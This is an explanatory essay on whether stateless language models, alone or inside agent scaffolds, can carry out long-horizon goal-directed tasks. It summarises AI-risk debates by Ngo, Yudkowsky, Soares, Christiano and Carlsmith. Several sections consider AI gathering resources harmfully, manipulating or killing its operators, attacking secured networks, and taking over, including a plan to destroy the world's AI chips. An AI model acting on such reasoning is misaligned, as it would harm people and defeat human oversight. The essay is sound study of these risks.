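# Can a stateless language model do tasks that need sustained, goal-directed action in the real world?

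## What is a stateless language model, and which tasks are in dispute?

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was the largest such network of its time, and it could do many language tasks from a written instruction or a few examples. It had no memory between uses, no contact with the world beyond the text it was given, and no evident goals. Between 2020 and 2022, people concerned with the risks of AI began to argue over what a similar but more capable network could do. Some thought such a network might design nanotechnology, defeat computer-security experts or persuade a whole population. Others held that these tasks need a general system that pursues goals over time.

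The argument has continued since GPT-3. The leading systems of late 2026 still call a network of this kind, usually inside a loop, but they can do far more than GPT-3 could. Anthropic's model page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes engineering work that runs for days.

### GPT-3 as a function

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a network with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any previous comparable language model. Parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that determine a network's output for a given input. OpenAI set them by training the network on 300 billion tokens of text, most of it from the web. A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word ("is") or a fragment of a word ("ing"). At each point in the training text, the procedure adjusted the weights slightly to give the token that actually came next a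 higher probability. After training, the weights stayed fixed.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) sets out the steps for the transformer, the type of network to which GPT-3 belongs. A program first cuts the text into tokens. The network replaces each token with a list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3) that represents the token and its position. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes how much each earlier token matters to the current one and mixes their lists in those proportions. After the last layer, the network converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The numbers move only from the first layer to the last, with no loops.

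The usual notation for the output is

p(next token | text so far),

which reads "the probability of the next token, given the text so far". The probability of a longer text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ follows by multiplication:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

An ordinary program outside the network turns the network's lists of probabilities into text. For example, if the input is "The key is in the", the network might give "drawer" a probability of 0.30 and "door" 0.22, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens (the figures are invented). The program picks one token at random according to these probabilities. If it picks "door", it adds the word to the input and calls the network again with "The key is in the door". If a full stop now has a probability of 0.5, the probability of continuing the original input with "door." was 0.22 × 0.5, or 0.11. The program repeats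 this cycle until the text is finished.

The network keeps no record that "drawer" was the more likely word earlier. If a person had typed "The key is in the door", the second call would have given exactly the same probabilities. Only the text passes from one step to the next, so it is the only memory. Companies do store intermediate results for text the network has already processed, to save time and money, but this doesn't affect the argument because the network would compute the same numbers again from the same text.

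The memory is also limited in size. Every model has a context window, the longest text it can take into account at once. GPT-3's was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. If a conversation grew longer than that, the program had to cut part of it, and the cut text no longer affected the output. Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 model, has a window of one million tokens, about 500 times as large (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.1*).

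A network without memory can still have a great deal of knowledge, stored in its weights during training. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in the trivia test TriviaQA with no examples and no reference text. It could also pick up a task from its input. In their "few-shot" tests, they put between 10 and 100 worked examples before a new case, such as English phrases with their French translations followed by one English phrase alone. GPT-3 often did better with the examples than without them. But the weights did not change, so a later call without the examples got no benefit from them.

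### Four separate properties

Descriptions of GPT-3 tend to conflate four properties that need separate definitions, as if a system without memory must also lack goals.

A system is stateless if it keeps nothing between calls, so its output depends only on its fixed weights and the text supplied. Suppose someone asks GPT-3 to choose a secret number from 1 to 100 and answer "higher" or "lower" to each guess. A human player would remember the number, but GPT-3 has nowhere to store it outside the text. If the number isn't in the text, GPT-3 computes each answer afresh from the transcript, and its answers may not all fit one number.

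A non-embedded system has no sensors, actuators or ongoing contact with the world, and does not need to represent itself as part of it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, and her plans have to allow for what may happen to her. GPT-3 is further from Emmy's position than Alexei is, because it has no game to play. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen, an enthusiast for the model, conceded that it did nothing like steering a robot and was "'just' a text prediction model". GPT-3 runs on physical computers, but the definition concerns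 only what the system has contact with and what it has to represent.

A system is goal-directed if it steers towards one outcome from many starting points and past many obstacles. A taxi driver can get a passenger to the station from any address in town, and will take another street if the first is closed. A train can reach the station only along its own track, and a fallen tree will stop it. This definition covers only behaviour, not what happens inside the driver or a neural network.

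Temporal coherence means keeping actions consistent with one aim over many steps or a long time. A builder shows it by laying drains in March for a house that will be standing in October. A toddler who gets round three obstacles to reach a biscuit, then forgets the biscuit a minute later, is pursuing a goal but with very little coherence over time.

Familiar systems combine the four in different ways.

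| System | Stateless | Non-embedded | Goal-directed | Temporally coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple thermostat | Yes | No: it has a sensor and a switch | Yes, for one temperature | Yes |
| Garden watering timer | No: it keeps the time | No: it opens a valve | No: it waters in the rain | Yes |
| Pocket calculator with a memory key | No | Yes | No | No |
| Toddler after a biscuit | No | No | Yes | No |
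| Chess program given only the current position | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the board | Yes, for one game |

Of these, the chess program is the most like GPT-3. It computes each move from scratch and stores nothing between moves, yet forty moves in a row can be part of the same attack because the board preserves the effect of each move. But a page of text about a laboratory or a company, unlike a chessboard, does not show everything that matters.

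GPT-3 was stateless and non-embedded by construction. Its developers, Brown and colleagues, were modest about the other two properties. They reported that its longer passages began to lose coherence and sometimes contradicted themselves. They also suggested that useful language systems, such as virtual assistants, might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions than as making predictions, and expected that pure prediction would need another method added to it.

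### The network, the text and the whole system

In a sentence such as "GPT-3 has no goals", the name "GPT-3" can refer to three things. The first is the network, which turns a text into probabilities. The second is the text that the network generates over many forward passes. The third is the whole system, which consists of the network, the programs that call it, the tools those programs can operate, and the people who set the task and use the results.

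Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned against confusing a language model with the larger system that contains it. His example was SayCan, in which a language model helps control a robot. The model suggests actions without taking into account what the robot can do at that moment in its surroundings, so other parts of the system have to supply that information. A chatbot is a simpler case, which *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes as a language model inside a larger system that takes turns with the user.

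The generated text can have features that are hard to locate in any single forward pass. If a prompt opens a story about a burglar who wants a certain painting, the network will tend to give high probability to sentences in which the burglar still wants it. After several pages, the story has a character with an aim and perhaps a plan. That aim is in the text, which the network processes again on each call. Whether the network itself has anything that should be called an aim is a separate question.

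*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, handles a request such as adding a diagram to a project's documentation. A program on the user's computer assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model's output may be a request to run a command, such as one that prints a file's contents. The program runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model outputs a message to the user. A program that does this work is called a scaffold. A model together with its scaffold and tools, working towards a task over many calls, is called an agent.

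The network in this arrangement is as stateless as GPT-3 was. Codex sends the whole history with each request, and replaces the history with a shorter version when it nears the limit of the context window. Developers who use Anthropic's models have to do much the same. Anthropic's guide *Using the Messages API* tells them to send the full conversation every time, and adds that they can write the model's earlier turns themselves. A newer option stores the conversation for a short while on Anthropic's server, outside the network. Memory can also be kept in files. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a place to store notes while it played the computer card game Slay the Spire, which improved its play. So a system can have a lasting memory and act on the world even though the network inside it can do neither.

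The answer to "Can GPT-3 do it?" therefore depends on whether "it" is a task for the network, the text or the whole system. If the task is to break into a company's mail server, the network can be judged only on whether its probabilities favour the right continuation, because a forward pass yields probabilities for just one token. The text can be judged on whether a run would produce a correct series of commands. The whole system can be judged on whether anyone gets into the server once a program has executed the commands, returned the error messages and let the model try again, perhaps with a person helping. These answers can differ. Correct commands have no effect if nobody runs them, and poor commands may succeed if an expert repairs them along the way, though much of the credit is then the expert's. A capable model may also fail because the scaffold cut an important line from the history.

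### The three tasks

The disputed tasks seem to require things that a single prompt rarely supplies. They depend on local facts that nobody has written down, or at least put in the prompt. They may need experiments, because no existing text contains the answer. Some involve opponents who adapt, and all of them take a long time. The mix of these demands varies by task.

**Designing nanotechnology** here means designing machines whose parts are molecules, each in its intended place. The example is prominent largely because of a written debate in September 2021 between Ngo and Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk. Yudkowsky described tiny self-replicating machines that could work in the open air and destroy the world's AI chips. He said this was not his actual plan, but an indication of the scale of feat he had in mind. He noted that such machines would have to operate in an open world full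 of complicated details. The hardest requirement seems to be experiment. A designer has to know how particular molecules behave in water, in heat and next to one another, and where nobody has measured this, somebody must either calculate it reliably or make the molecules and test them. The designer also has to account for conditions in the particular laboratory, such as an impure batch of a chemical or an instrument that reads slightly high. Several rounds of design, synthesis and testing could take years. However, molecules do not change their behaviour to frustrate the designer. Much also depends on whether success means producing a design, which is text, or a working machine.

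**Defeating computer-security experts.** An attacker has to get into systems that skilled people guard, and often has to stay there unnoticed. Success depends heavily on local facts, such as which version of a program is running, which test server the staff forgot to switch off, and who uses the same password twice. An attacker can discover many of these by trial and error, because a computer responds to a probe in a fraction of a second. The defenders are the greater difficulty. They study their logs, repair the weakness that let the attacker in and change the passwords, so a good plan may stop working within days. Brown and colleagues, who considered how criminals and governments might misuse GPT-3, described attackers ranging from people with little skill to well-funded groups, often state-backed, with "long-term agendas". The work of these groups, over weeks or months, seems to require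 memory and a consistent goal.

**Persuading a population.** A language model can plainly write a persuasive letter to one reader, but shifting the opinion of millions takes a campaign. Its success depends on what particular groups already believe, whom they trust and what was in the news that morning. Campaigners can test messages, but the feedback is slow and hard to interpret because opinion polls move for many reasons at once. Rival campaigns respond, journalists investigate, and social media companies delete accounts. Consistency also matters, over months and across a very large number of messages. Brown and colleagues gave the example of a disinformation bot whose output is reliable 99% of the time and incoherent the other 1%. Such a bot might save its operators a lot of labour, but a person would still have to check its output, which limits how large the operation can grow.

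## Why would hard real-world tasks need a goal-directed system?

When people say that a hard task "needs" a goal-directed system, they may be making any of three claims. The strongest is the logical claim that no other kind of system could do the task. A weaker claim, about training, is that developers looking for a system that can do the task will find a goal-directed one first. The weakest is that other systems could do the task but would need more money, computing power or human labour. People in this debate often argue about different claims, with one side defending the claim about training while the other attacks the logical one.

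### Deep and shallow patterns

In his September 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that an AI could understand the world much better than people do and still be much less "agentic", roughly meaning that it would lack large aims and the ability to pursue them over a long time. He saw GPT-3 as some evidence for this, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky disagreed on several grounds, but later asked readers not to describe any of them as his main argument, since he had chosen them to answer Ngo's particular doubts.

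He described hard problems as searches. The solver has to find an input that, once the world has acted on it, gives a result with a high score. In symbols, the task is to find an x for which

score(result(x))

is high. For an engineer, x might be the design of a bridge. The result is what traffic and wind do to the bridge, and the score depends on whether it stands and what it cost. For a cat, x is a series of muscle movements, and a high score is a mouse. There are far too many possible designs or movements to try at random, so a good solver must somehow take account of what each would lead to. In this debate, a system that chooses its outputs by their expected effects is a "consequentialist". The word has nothing to do with the moral theory here.

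A system may solve hard tasks without any visible search inside it. Yudkowsky said that when a cat misses a mouse, its brain changes slightly, and its next pounce may draw on changes selected over many failures without weighing any options. Training a neural network also consists of many small changes in the direction of success, so a network might steer toward a goal well even if nobody can find a planner inside it. Ngo raised the case of a poet who writes line by line, thinking only a few words ahead, and still ends up with a long, highly polished poem. This resembles how GPT-3 works. Yudkowsky answered that planning is only one way to succeed at search, and that the danger came from the strength of the search rather than the details of the method.

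Yudkowsky also held that different hard tasks draw on the same skills. A system that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, because steering and braking don't depend on the car's color. He thought the skills behind science, engineering and manipulating people overlapped similarly, though less obviously. Human ancestors did well by chipping flint axes and outwitting one another, and the same kind of brain later built nuclear power stations. He argued that a hard task contains many subproblems, and he expected training to find a few general, "deep" patterns that together solve them all before it found a separate trick for each one.

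Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had few of them. He described it as an interaction between "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns". A shallow pattern fails when a problem differs slightly from the training examples. For instance, a model might know that 27 × 18 is 486 but be unable to give the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. Yudkowsky would have liked to say that such a gap in GPT-4 would not surprise him, but he admitted that Codex, then OpenAI's new model for writing programs, had already shown the two skills to be close together.

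He suspected that adding more layers would not by itself lead to a "GPT-6" that was a true AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as versatile as a person). Part of his reason was that GPT-3 had no setting that would make it search harder, whereas MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, can look further ahead when it has more computing time. Developers have since changed how they train and run their models as well as how large they make them, so his forecast about adding layers alone has never been cleanly tested.

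Yudkowsky believed that somebody would have to use AI for a "pivotal act", his term for a single feat large enough to stop others from building dangerous AI. He argued that it would not help to perform this act only by predicting text, as some people had suggested, because the text would be about deep or agentic reasoning. For example, a network would need much of a brilliant engineer's ability to predict the next page of the engineer's notebook. His argument leaves open whether a text predictor could become that good. If one did, it would no longer be a collection of shallow patterns, and calling it a predictor would be no reason to think it safe. However, he thought that shallow patterns and a lot of search might be enough to prove a mathematical theorem slightly beyond human reach.

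Ngo thought humans were a misleading example. Their ancestors had to spend their days surviving rather than solving mathematics problems. Genes can pass on very little knowledge, so each person has to learn about the world from scratch, and Ngo thought this had made people more agentic. Social life also rewarded those who gained power over their group. A network that learns to answer questions faces none of these pressures. Ngo imagined an AI scientist trained only on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might be excellent at them and still forget what it was doing after a week, because its training had never rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting a system's attention span was an obvious precaution, but he doubted the limit would hold reliably. He recalled that an earlier language model, Transformer-XL, was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens and then worked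 on stretches of about 4,000.

The evidence available in 2021 did not settle the matter. GPT-3 could do many things that nobody had specifically trained it to do, which fitted Yudkowsky's view that skills overlap. Robin Hanson, an economist who had debated Yudkowsky in 2008, had expected AI to need separate training in many areas. Ngo granted that GPT-3 was evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's. But GPT-3 had acquired this breadth without much agency, which fitted Ngo's view.

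In a later discussion, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2021), Ngo also said he was not sure that Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism was precise enough to predict anything, and he asked for a case in which it had done so in advance. Yudkowsky compared the idea to probability theory, which helps people reason about many subjects but, unlike Newton's theory of gravity, did not predict a new planet. This is a fair defence of the idea as a way of thinking, but it gives much less support to a forecast about where shallow patterns will stop working, and the dispute was largely about that forecast.

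### Goal-directed plans

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's who moderated the debate, thought one point had not got across, and he wrote in his notes that the consequentialism, or goal-directedness, is in the plan and not in the thinking that produced it. A plan for a start-up that will succeed almost every time anyone follows it must explain how to spot a new competitor, how to respond, and how to get back on course after many other setbacks. It also can't work against itself. A plan to trade five oranges for two apples, and then two apples for four oranges, just loses an orange. A plan that avoids such waste and recovers from setbacks steers towards an outcome, whether it was written by an ambitious schemer or by a language model with no aims at all.

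John Wentworth, another researcher on AI risk, developed a similar argument in conversation with a blogger who writes as Raemon. Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, retold it as a partly fictional dialogue. The steps are roughly these:

1. Imagine a list of every possible plan for a hard task, such as curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work.
2. The list is unimaginably long, and most of the plans on it fail.
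3. Most of the plans that work keep steering towards the target and gather resources along the way, because money, equipment and influence help with almost anything.
4. Most ways of gathering resources conflict with human values. It takes little information to describe a process that steers towards a target, but a lot to describe everything that people care about.
5. A search for a plan that works will therefore tend to find one that gathers resources in a harmful way.

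None of these steps mentions an agent. Wentworth applied the argument to a question-answering system, an AI that only returns answers or plans and leaves all action to people. He said that someone who asks it for a hundred ways to cure cancer shouldn't expect half of them to be reasonable. The hard part is finding a good plan, whoever carries it out.

Soares added in a comment on the dialogue that real-world plans have to keep correcting course because a complete plan would have to cover every possible surprise. Suppose a research project has 30 experiments in a row, each with three possible outcomes. A plan written in advance would need instructions for 3³⁰ different histories, or about 206 trillion, but a scientist who waits for each result needs to make only 30 decisions. So a practical plan will at some point need the step "look at the result and work out what to do next", and something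 has to carry out that step. Soares made the same point about chess, where nobody could write down a full set of replies before the game starts.

Ngo replied to the dialogue by keeping every word of it except the task. He listed nine tasks and asked which ones the argument would still work for.

| Task | Ngo's view of the argument |
|---|---|
| A. Win a chess game against a grandmaster | Clearly fails |
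| B. Write a Shakespeare-level poem | Very likely fails |
| C. Solve the Riemann hypothesis | Probably fails |
| D. Found a billion-dollar company | Open |
| E. Cure cancer | Open |
| F. Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Open |
| G. Take over the USA | Open |
| H. Solve the alignment problem (make AI systems do what people intend) | Open |
| I. Take over the galaxy | Works, for the sake of argument |

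The argument is worded the same way in each case, so something else must explain why it fails for chess and works for the galaxy. People need a lot of agency to cure cancer, but Ngo noted that people are badly suited to many kinds of abstract thought, which is why computers beat them so easily at chess. Perhaps a system with less agency than a person could also beat people at cancer research.

Several readers tried to say which tasks a safe system could do. One thought that an arbitrarily powerful system would be dangerous even at chess, since it might drug the grandmaster to make sure it won. Ngo answered that he was asking about the first AI able to do each task, not the most powerful one imaginable. Another reader guessed that a safe system could do a task if it was easy enough or isolated enough from the real world. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the danger should begin at that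 level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. He agreed that highly agentic systems would do the tasks better, but denied that they were necessary for doing them very well.

A chess program does much of what Wentworth described. It corrects its course after every move by the opponent. It also gathers resources, by capturing pieces and controlling the centre of the board, because these help it to win. It doesn't try to obtain money or faster computers, because it represents only positions and moves. Resource-seeking therefore seems to extend as far as the world that a system can model and act on. A company founder's world includes banks, staff and regulators, and there is no obvious way to leave them out.

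On this reading, the argument depends less on how hard a task is than on how much of the world it involves. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is famously hard, but it does not require anyone's money or cooperation. Curing cancer is harder to classify, because Soares himself acknowledged that an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough, in which case nobody would need a plan that ran into these problems.

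The step about human values has a separate weakness. Even if most plans that work are harmful, the chance that a search finds a harmful one depends on how the search chooses among them. Most possible strings of tokens are gibberish, yet GPT-3 wrote readable English because training had made readable English more probable. A model trained on human writing is likely to start with the kinds of plan that people write, such as clinical trials and grant applications. But nobody has yet cured cancer with plans of that kind. If developers then reward the model only for success, they push it away from familiar plans and towards whatever works, which makes Wentworth's argument stronger again.

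### "Wanting" as behaviour

By late 2023, language models were widely used and still showed few signs of having aims of their own. Some people asked when those who had predicted goal-directed AI would admit their mistake. Soares (2023) replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that the AI of the time was also poor at long tasks, such as large, novel engineering projects. He considered its lack of wants and its failure at long tasks to be "more-or-less the same fact".

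He used "wanting" in what he called the behaviourist sense, which is nearly the same as goal-directedness. An AI wants an outcome in this sense if it keeps bringing that outcome about despite obstacles, whether or not it feels any desire. People might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long projects in the real world keep running into surprises. A system that switched to a new target after each surprise would rarely finish anything, so a system that does finish must keep returning to the same target.

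Soares also claimed, with less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. People evolved to want good food, warmth and the admiration of their friends. In their ancestors' environment, these wants led to many surviving children, so an observer might have thought that people were trying to have as many descendants as possible. But people later invented birth control and used it to have fewer children while still pursuing the same wants.

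Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments below the post that a language model can answer the question "Which action would get the most X?" without wanting X. If someone asks about Y instead, it will suggest ways to get Y. With tools, such a model will often achieve X despite obstacles, so by Soares's definition it already wants X. But the user can change what it wants in this sense by changing the prompt. Arguments about the danger of AI depend on wants that people can't control or test for, and Christiano thought Soares had switched from one meaning of "want" to the other.

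Christiano also asked for an example of a task that AI would be unable to do before it became "want-y". Models were already getting better at longer tasks, and he thought people who shared Soares's view should be changing their minds somewhat. He did expect more capable systems to be more likely to want things, but his reason was that a system that earns high rewards in many different situations may come to want the reward itself, or something that usually goes with it. That risk comes from how developers train a system and has no special connection with the length of its tasks.

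Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, defended Soares. He said that wanting was a matter of degree, and that a language model with suitable instructions and a scaffold already wanted things to some extent. He thought it was important whether people could see and control those wants, but preferred to keep that question separate from the definition of wanting. A system that wanted only what its prompt told it to want would be very safe, he said, but would still want something. Christiano replied that, in that case, it would be better to show people language-model agents achieving goals and warn that such agents would become more worrying as they improved. Kokotajlo said that this was almost exactly the pitch he had been giving.

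They agreed on more than the argument suggested, but Soares made a stronger claim than the one in his title. He wrote that success at long tasks without more wanting would be contradictory, or at least extremely surprising. He is right almost by definition about the whole system, including the scaffold and the people who use it, because a system that reliably finishes a long project despite many obstacles is steering towards an outcome. That doesn't mean the network inside has a lasting aim.

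Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, described how an AI could carry out a long project without having the project's goal as its own. Suppose that a project takes six months, and that a person reviews the AI's work one hour at a time, rating each action by how useful it looks for the final aim. The AI learns to take actions that a reviewer will approve of, and the ratings keep the project on course. Greenblatt thought that companies often work this way. Another commenter objected that employees do want something, which is to satisfy their bosses. Greenblatt agreed, but doubted that they need to want the company's long-term success. He also accepted that an AI trained on hourly ratings might perform worse than one trained on final results. If so, goal-directed networks would have a performance advantage, but long projects would not logically require them.

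According to a later review of Soares's post, someone worried about AI may be glad that language models don't work hard towards distant goals on their own. But an investor who wants an AI that can run a company sees this as a defect and pays people to fix it.

### Necessary, first or cheapest

Yudkowsky's claim that hard tasks need a goal-directed system was about the first capable system that existing methods were likely to produce. He did not think such systems were logically necessary. When Ngo summarised him as saying that an AI able to solve very difficult tasks "will need to" search in a general and flexible way, Yudkowsky corrected him: "Very very little is universally necessary over the design space." He thought that somebody with enough knowledge could build a system that could drive red cars but not blue ones.

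The closest result to a proof that hard tasks need a goal-directed system is about knowledge of the world. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that receives goals and acts to achieve them must have learned an accurate model of its surroundings if it comes close enough to the best possible performance on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals. The proof works out the model from the agent's choices. A simplified example with invented figures shows how.

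Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp 70% of the time. An outsider who doesn't know this offers the agent two goals for the next ten presses: light the lamp more than six times, or six times or fewer. A capable agent chooses "more than six", because the chance of that is about 65%. The outsider then raises the dividing line to seven. The chance of more than seven is only about 38%, so the agent now chooses "seven or fewer". From the point where the agent switches, the outsider can infer that the lamp lights roughly seven times in ten. By offering enough such choices, the outsider can reconstruct how the agent's surroundings behave.

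The original proof assumed that the agent could see the full state of its surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it. It also covers less general agents, by using only goals made up of two subgoals. These results show that a capable agent must model its surroundings, but not that it must have goals of its own. Each goal comes from outside the agent, much as a prompt does. A stateless network could in principle meet the conditions, since its input can contain the goal and a record of what has happened so far.

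The claim about training has no comparable proof, and the main evidence for it is the history of one species, humans. Yudkowsky noted that no other animal smelts iron, although many would benefit from iron claws. Beavers build dams with specialised abilities, but only a species that could learn entirely new subjects developed metalworking. He granted that animals are not a reliable guide to AI, since no animal evolved to play chess, yet narrow programs play it better than any human.

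Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that plans with a very large impact require consequentialist reasoning, but disagreed about how AI would develop it. In their exchange, Shah expected the rules of thumb inside AI systems to become gradually less shallow, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. A gradual change would leave more room for systems that are useful at hard tasks but only slightly goal-directed. Shah wished the original debate had spent more time on whether such systems could do valuable research. Yudkowsky answered that AI able to do better alignment research than people would be dangerous because of the power of the work, regardless of how the AI did it.

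In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) made a more cautious case, based mostly on usefulness. He used "agentic planning" to mean making and carrying out plans, based on models of the world, in pursuit of objectives. This is narrower than goal-directed behaviour. MuZero qualifies, but a thermostat doesn't, because it keeps a room at one temperature without planning. A system that only answers questions can also qualify if it chooses its answers to promote an objective. Writing a plan is not enough. A model like GPT-3, asked to continue the sentence "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan", may produce a good plan simply because that is the likely continuation. Carlsmith thought that such a model might plan while generating text, but that its output alone might not reveal whether it did.

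Carlsmith gave three reasons to expect agentic planning in advanced AI. Planning is useful for many tasks people want done, particularly in new and complicated situations that allow little trial and error. The systems that are easiest to build may also be ones that plan. Similarly, if flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, people will make flammable tables, even if they would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Finally, planning might develop in a system without its designers intending it, because it helps with the system's intended task. Carlsmith put the most weight on usefulness, and wrote that he would find it a substantial source of comfort if planning turned out to have no special advantage for the tasks people care about.

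He was wary of stronger claims. People have often predicted that AI will need the same abilities humans use for a task, and his impression was that these predictions had a poor record. For example, by 2021, AI systems could to some degree write complex code and play the strategy game StarCraft well, but it was unclear whether they did the high-level planning that someone might have expected these tasks to require.

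Carlsmith also showed how a company might automate its chief executive's long-term planning without building a single planner. One system could generate plans, and another could predict their effect on earnings. A third could predict whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth could divide the chosen plan into smaller tasks for other systems. None of the four would need the goal of raising earnings, but the combined system would plan to raise them. People could do some of the work, such as judging the plans, which would give them a check on the rest of the system. But Carlsmith expected people to hold the system back more and more as its other parts became faster and more sophisticated, giving companies a growing incentive to automate those jobs too.

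## Could a system that only answers questions be enough?

People who think hard tasks don't need a goal-directed AI usually imagine the AI supplying designs, predictions or plans, and people deciding what to do with them. Some proposals split the work among many limited systems, while others rely on one very capable system that writes complete plans.

### Many bounded services

The engineer Eric Drexler set out the most detailed proposal for limited systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He started from the fact that people want AI for particular jobs, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. A system that does one of these jobs provides a service. It takes a bounded task, uses a bounded amount of time and computing power, delivers a result and stops.

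Drexler argued that a large enough collection of services could do everything people expect from a superintelligent agent, because one of the services would be developing new ones. If nobody had yet automated the design of water filters, for instance, developers would use AI tools to build and test a system that did it. The collection would be general and would keep improving, but no part of it would need a long-term goal. Drexler accepted that people could also build broad, goal-pursuing agents, but he doubted that they would need them to get the benefits of advanced AI.

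The history of chess gives this view some support. In 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with the game. Programs that can only play chess now beat every human player.

A call to GPT-3 also fits Drexler's description of a service. GPT-3 can translate in one call and write a poem in the next, but each job begins with a prompt and ends with the text GPT-3 produces.

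The difficulty is in combining the services. A campaign to persuade a population might use one service to write messages, another to predict how readers will react and a third to analyse polls. A person or another service has to choose the order, notice when a message has failed and decide what to try instead. The goal remains with people if they do this work, but if a service does it, the collection as a whole becomes goal-directed, like the automated chief executive that Carlsmith described.

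It is also unclear whether the services for the hardest tasks could stay narrow. In his debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he didn't believe that designing nanomachines would take only the kind of thinking used in protein folding. If it did, he said, people might safely do it with a successor to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He thought an AI could be superhuman at designing nanomachines without being superhuman at understanding and manipulating people, though developers wouldn't get such an AI by default. Ngo thought people could make up for much of what a narrower system lacked. He also suggested comparing how much reward a system in training would gain from modelling people with how much it would gain from getting better at engineering, though nobody had measured this in 2021.

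### A planner for hypothetical situations

Ngo also considered a single system that could make much better plans than any human but would only write them down. Yudkowsky asked where the added safety was supposed to come from. He said that if an AI designs a nanomachine and encodes it as a DNA string, it makes no obvious difference whether the AI sends the string to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email.

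Ngo then made the proposal more precise. The planner would take a description of a situation and a goal, and return a plan for getting from one to the other, even if the situation was imaginary. Similarly, a route finder will give someone in Leeds directions from Paris to Rome, and the person's location doesn't affect the calculation. Ngo distinguished such a planner from an agent that is trying to achieve something in the situation it is actually in.

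Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a planner might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. But he doubted that training would reliably produce one. A developer could reward a system only for plans about imaginary situations and still get a system with a different goal. He also noted that an output that would kill or mislead imaginary operators might do the same to the real ones. And the planner could become dangerous without any internal change if a user described the real world to it.

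Soares then raised an objection he expected from readers, that even a planner working on the real situation only describes a plan that would succeed, whereas an agent carries the plan out. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but replied that the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being the dangerous system. A shell command is a typed instruction to a computer, and a single line can pass one program's output to another program that executes it.

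When a plan consists of computer commands, as in an attack on a company's network, carrying it out takes little more than a short program that runs them. Codex's scaffold does this with somewhat more code. A plan for making a new molecule needs a laboratory, materials and probably several people, and a persuasion campaign needs accounts and an audience. The person who carries out the plan is therefore easier to remove from some tasks than from others.

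Ngo wondered whether training could make the planner spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. Ngo also suggested letting the planner output only a short, high-level description. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a one-line program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world, which is perfectly safe but useless. He argued that a useful short plan must have been hard to find, and that the danger lies in the system that found it.

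His answer is persuasive about long plans that nobody can check. It is weaker when a plan is hard to find but easy to understand, since a person can then judge the plan without trusting the planner.

### The "GPT-N" procedure

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. In the discussion that followed, one commenter argued that a future "GPT-N" could produce a plan for a huge task, such as destroying the world's AI chips, without being a goal-directed agent. In the commenter's brief sketch, people would ask the model for thousands of high-level plans, have it rate their feasibility, break each plan into steps and evaluate again. The table fills in the details, with invented numbers.

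| Step | What happens | Search or goal-directedness | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the task | A person writes the desired outcome into a prompt | The goal enters | Whole system: the person |
| 2. Generate | A program calls the network repeatedly until it has 1,000 different plans | Each plan steers towards the outcome on paper | Text |
| 3. Rate | In a fresh run for each plan, the model writes a feasibility score from 0 to 100 | None needed beyond judging one plan | Text |
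| 4. Select | The program keeps the ten plans with the highest scores | Search enters | Whole system: the program |
| 5. Break down and repair | The model divides each plan into 20 steps and scores them; the program requests replacements for weak steps | Search continues, now with correction of errors | Whole system: the program |
| 6. Act | People carry out the best plan | Steering in the real world | Whole system: the people |

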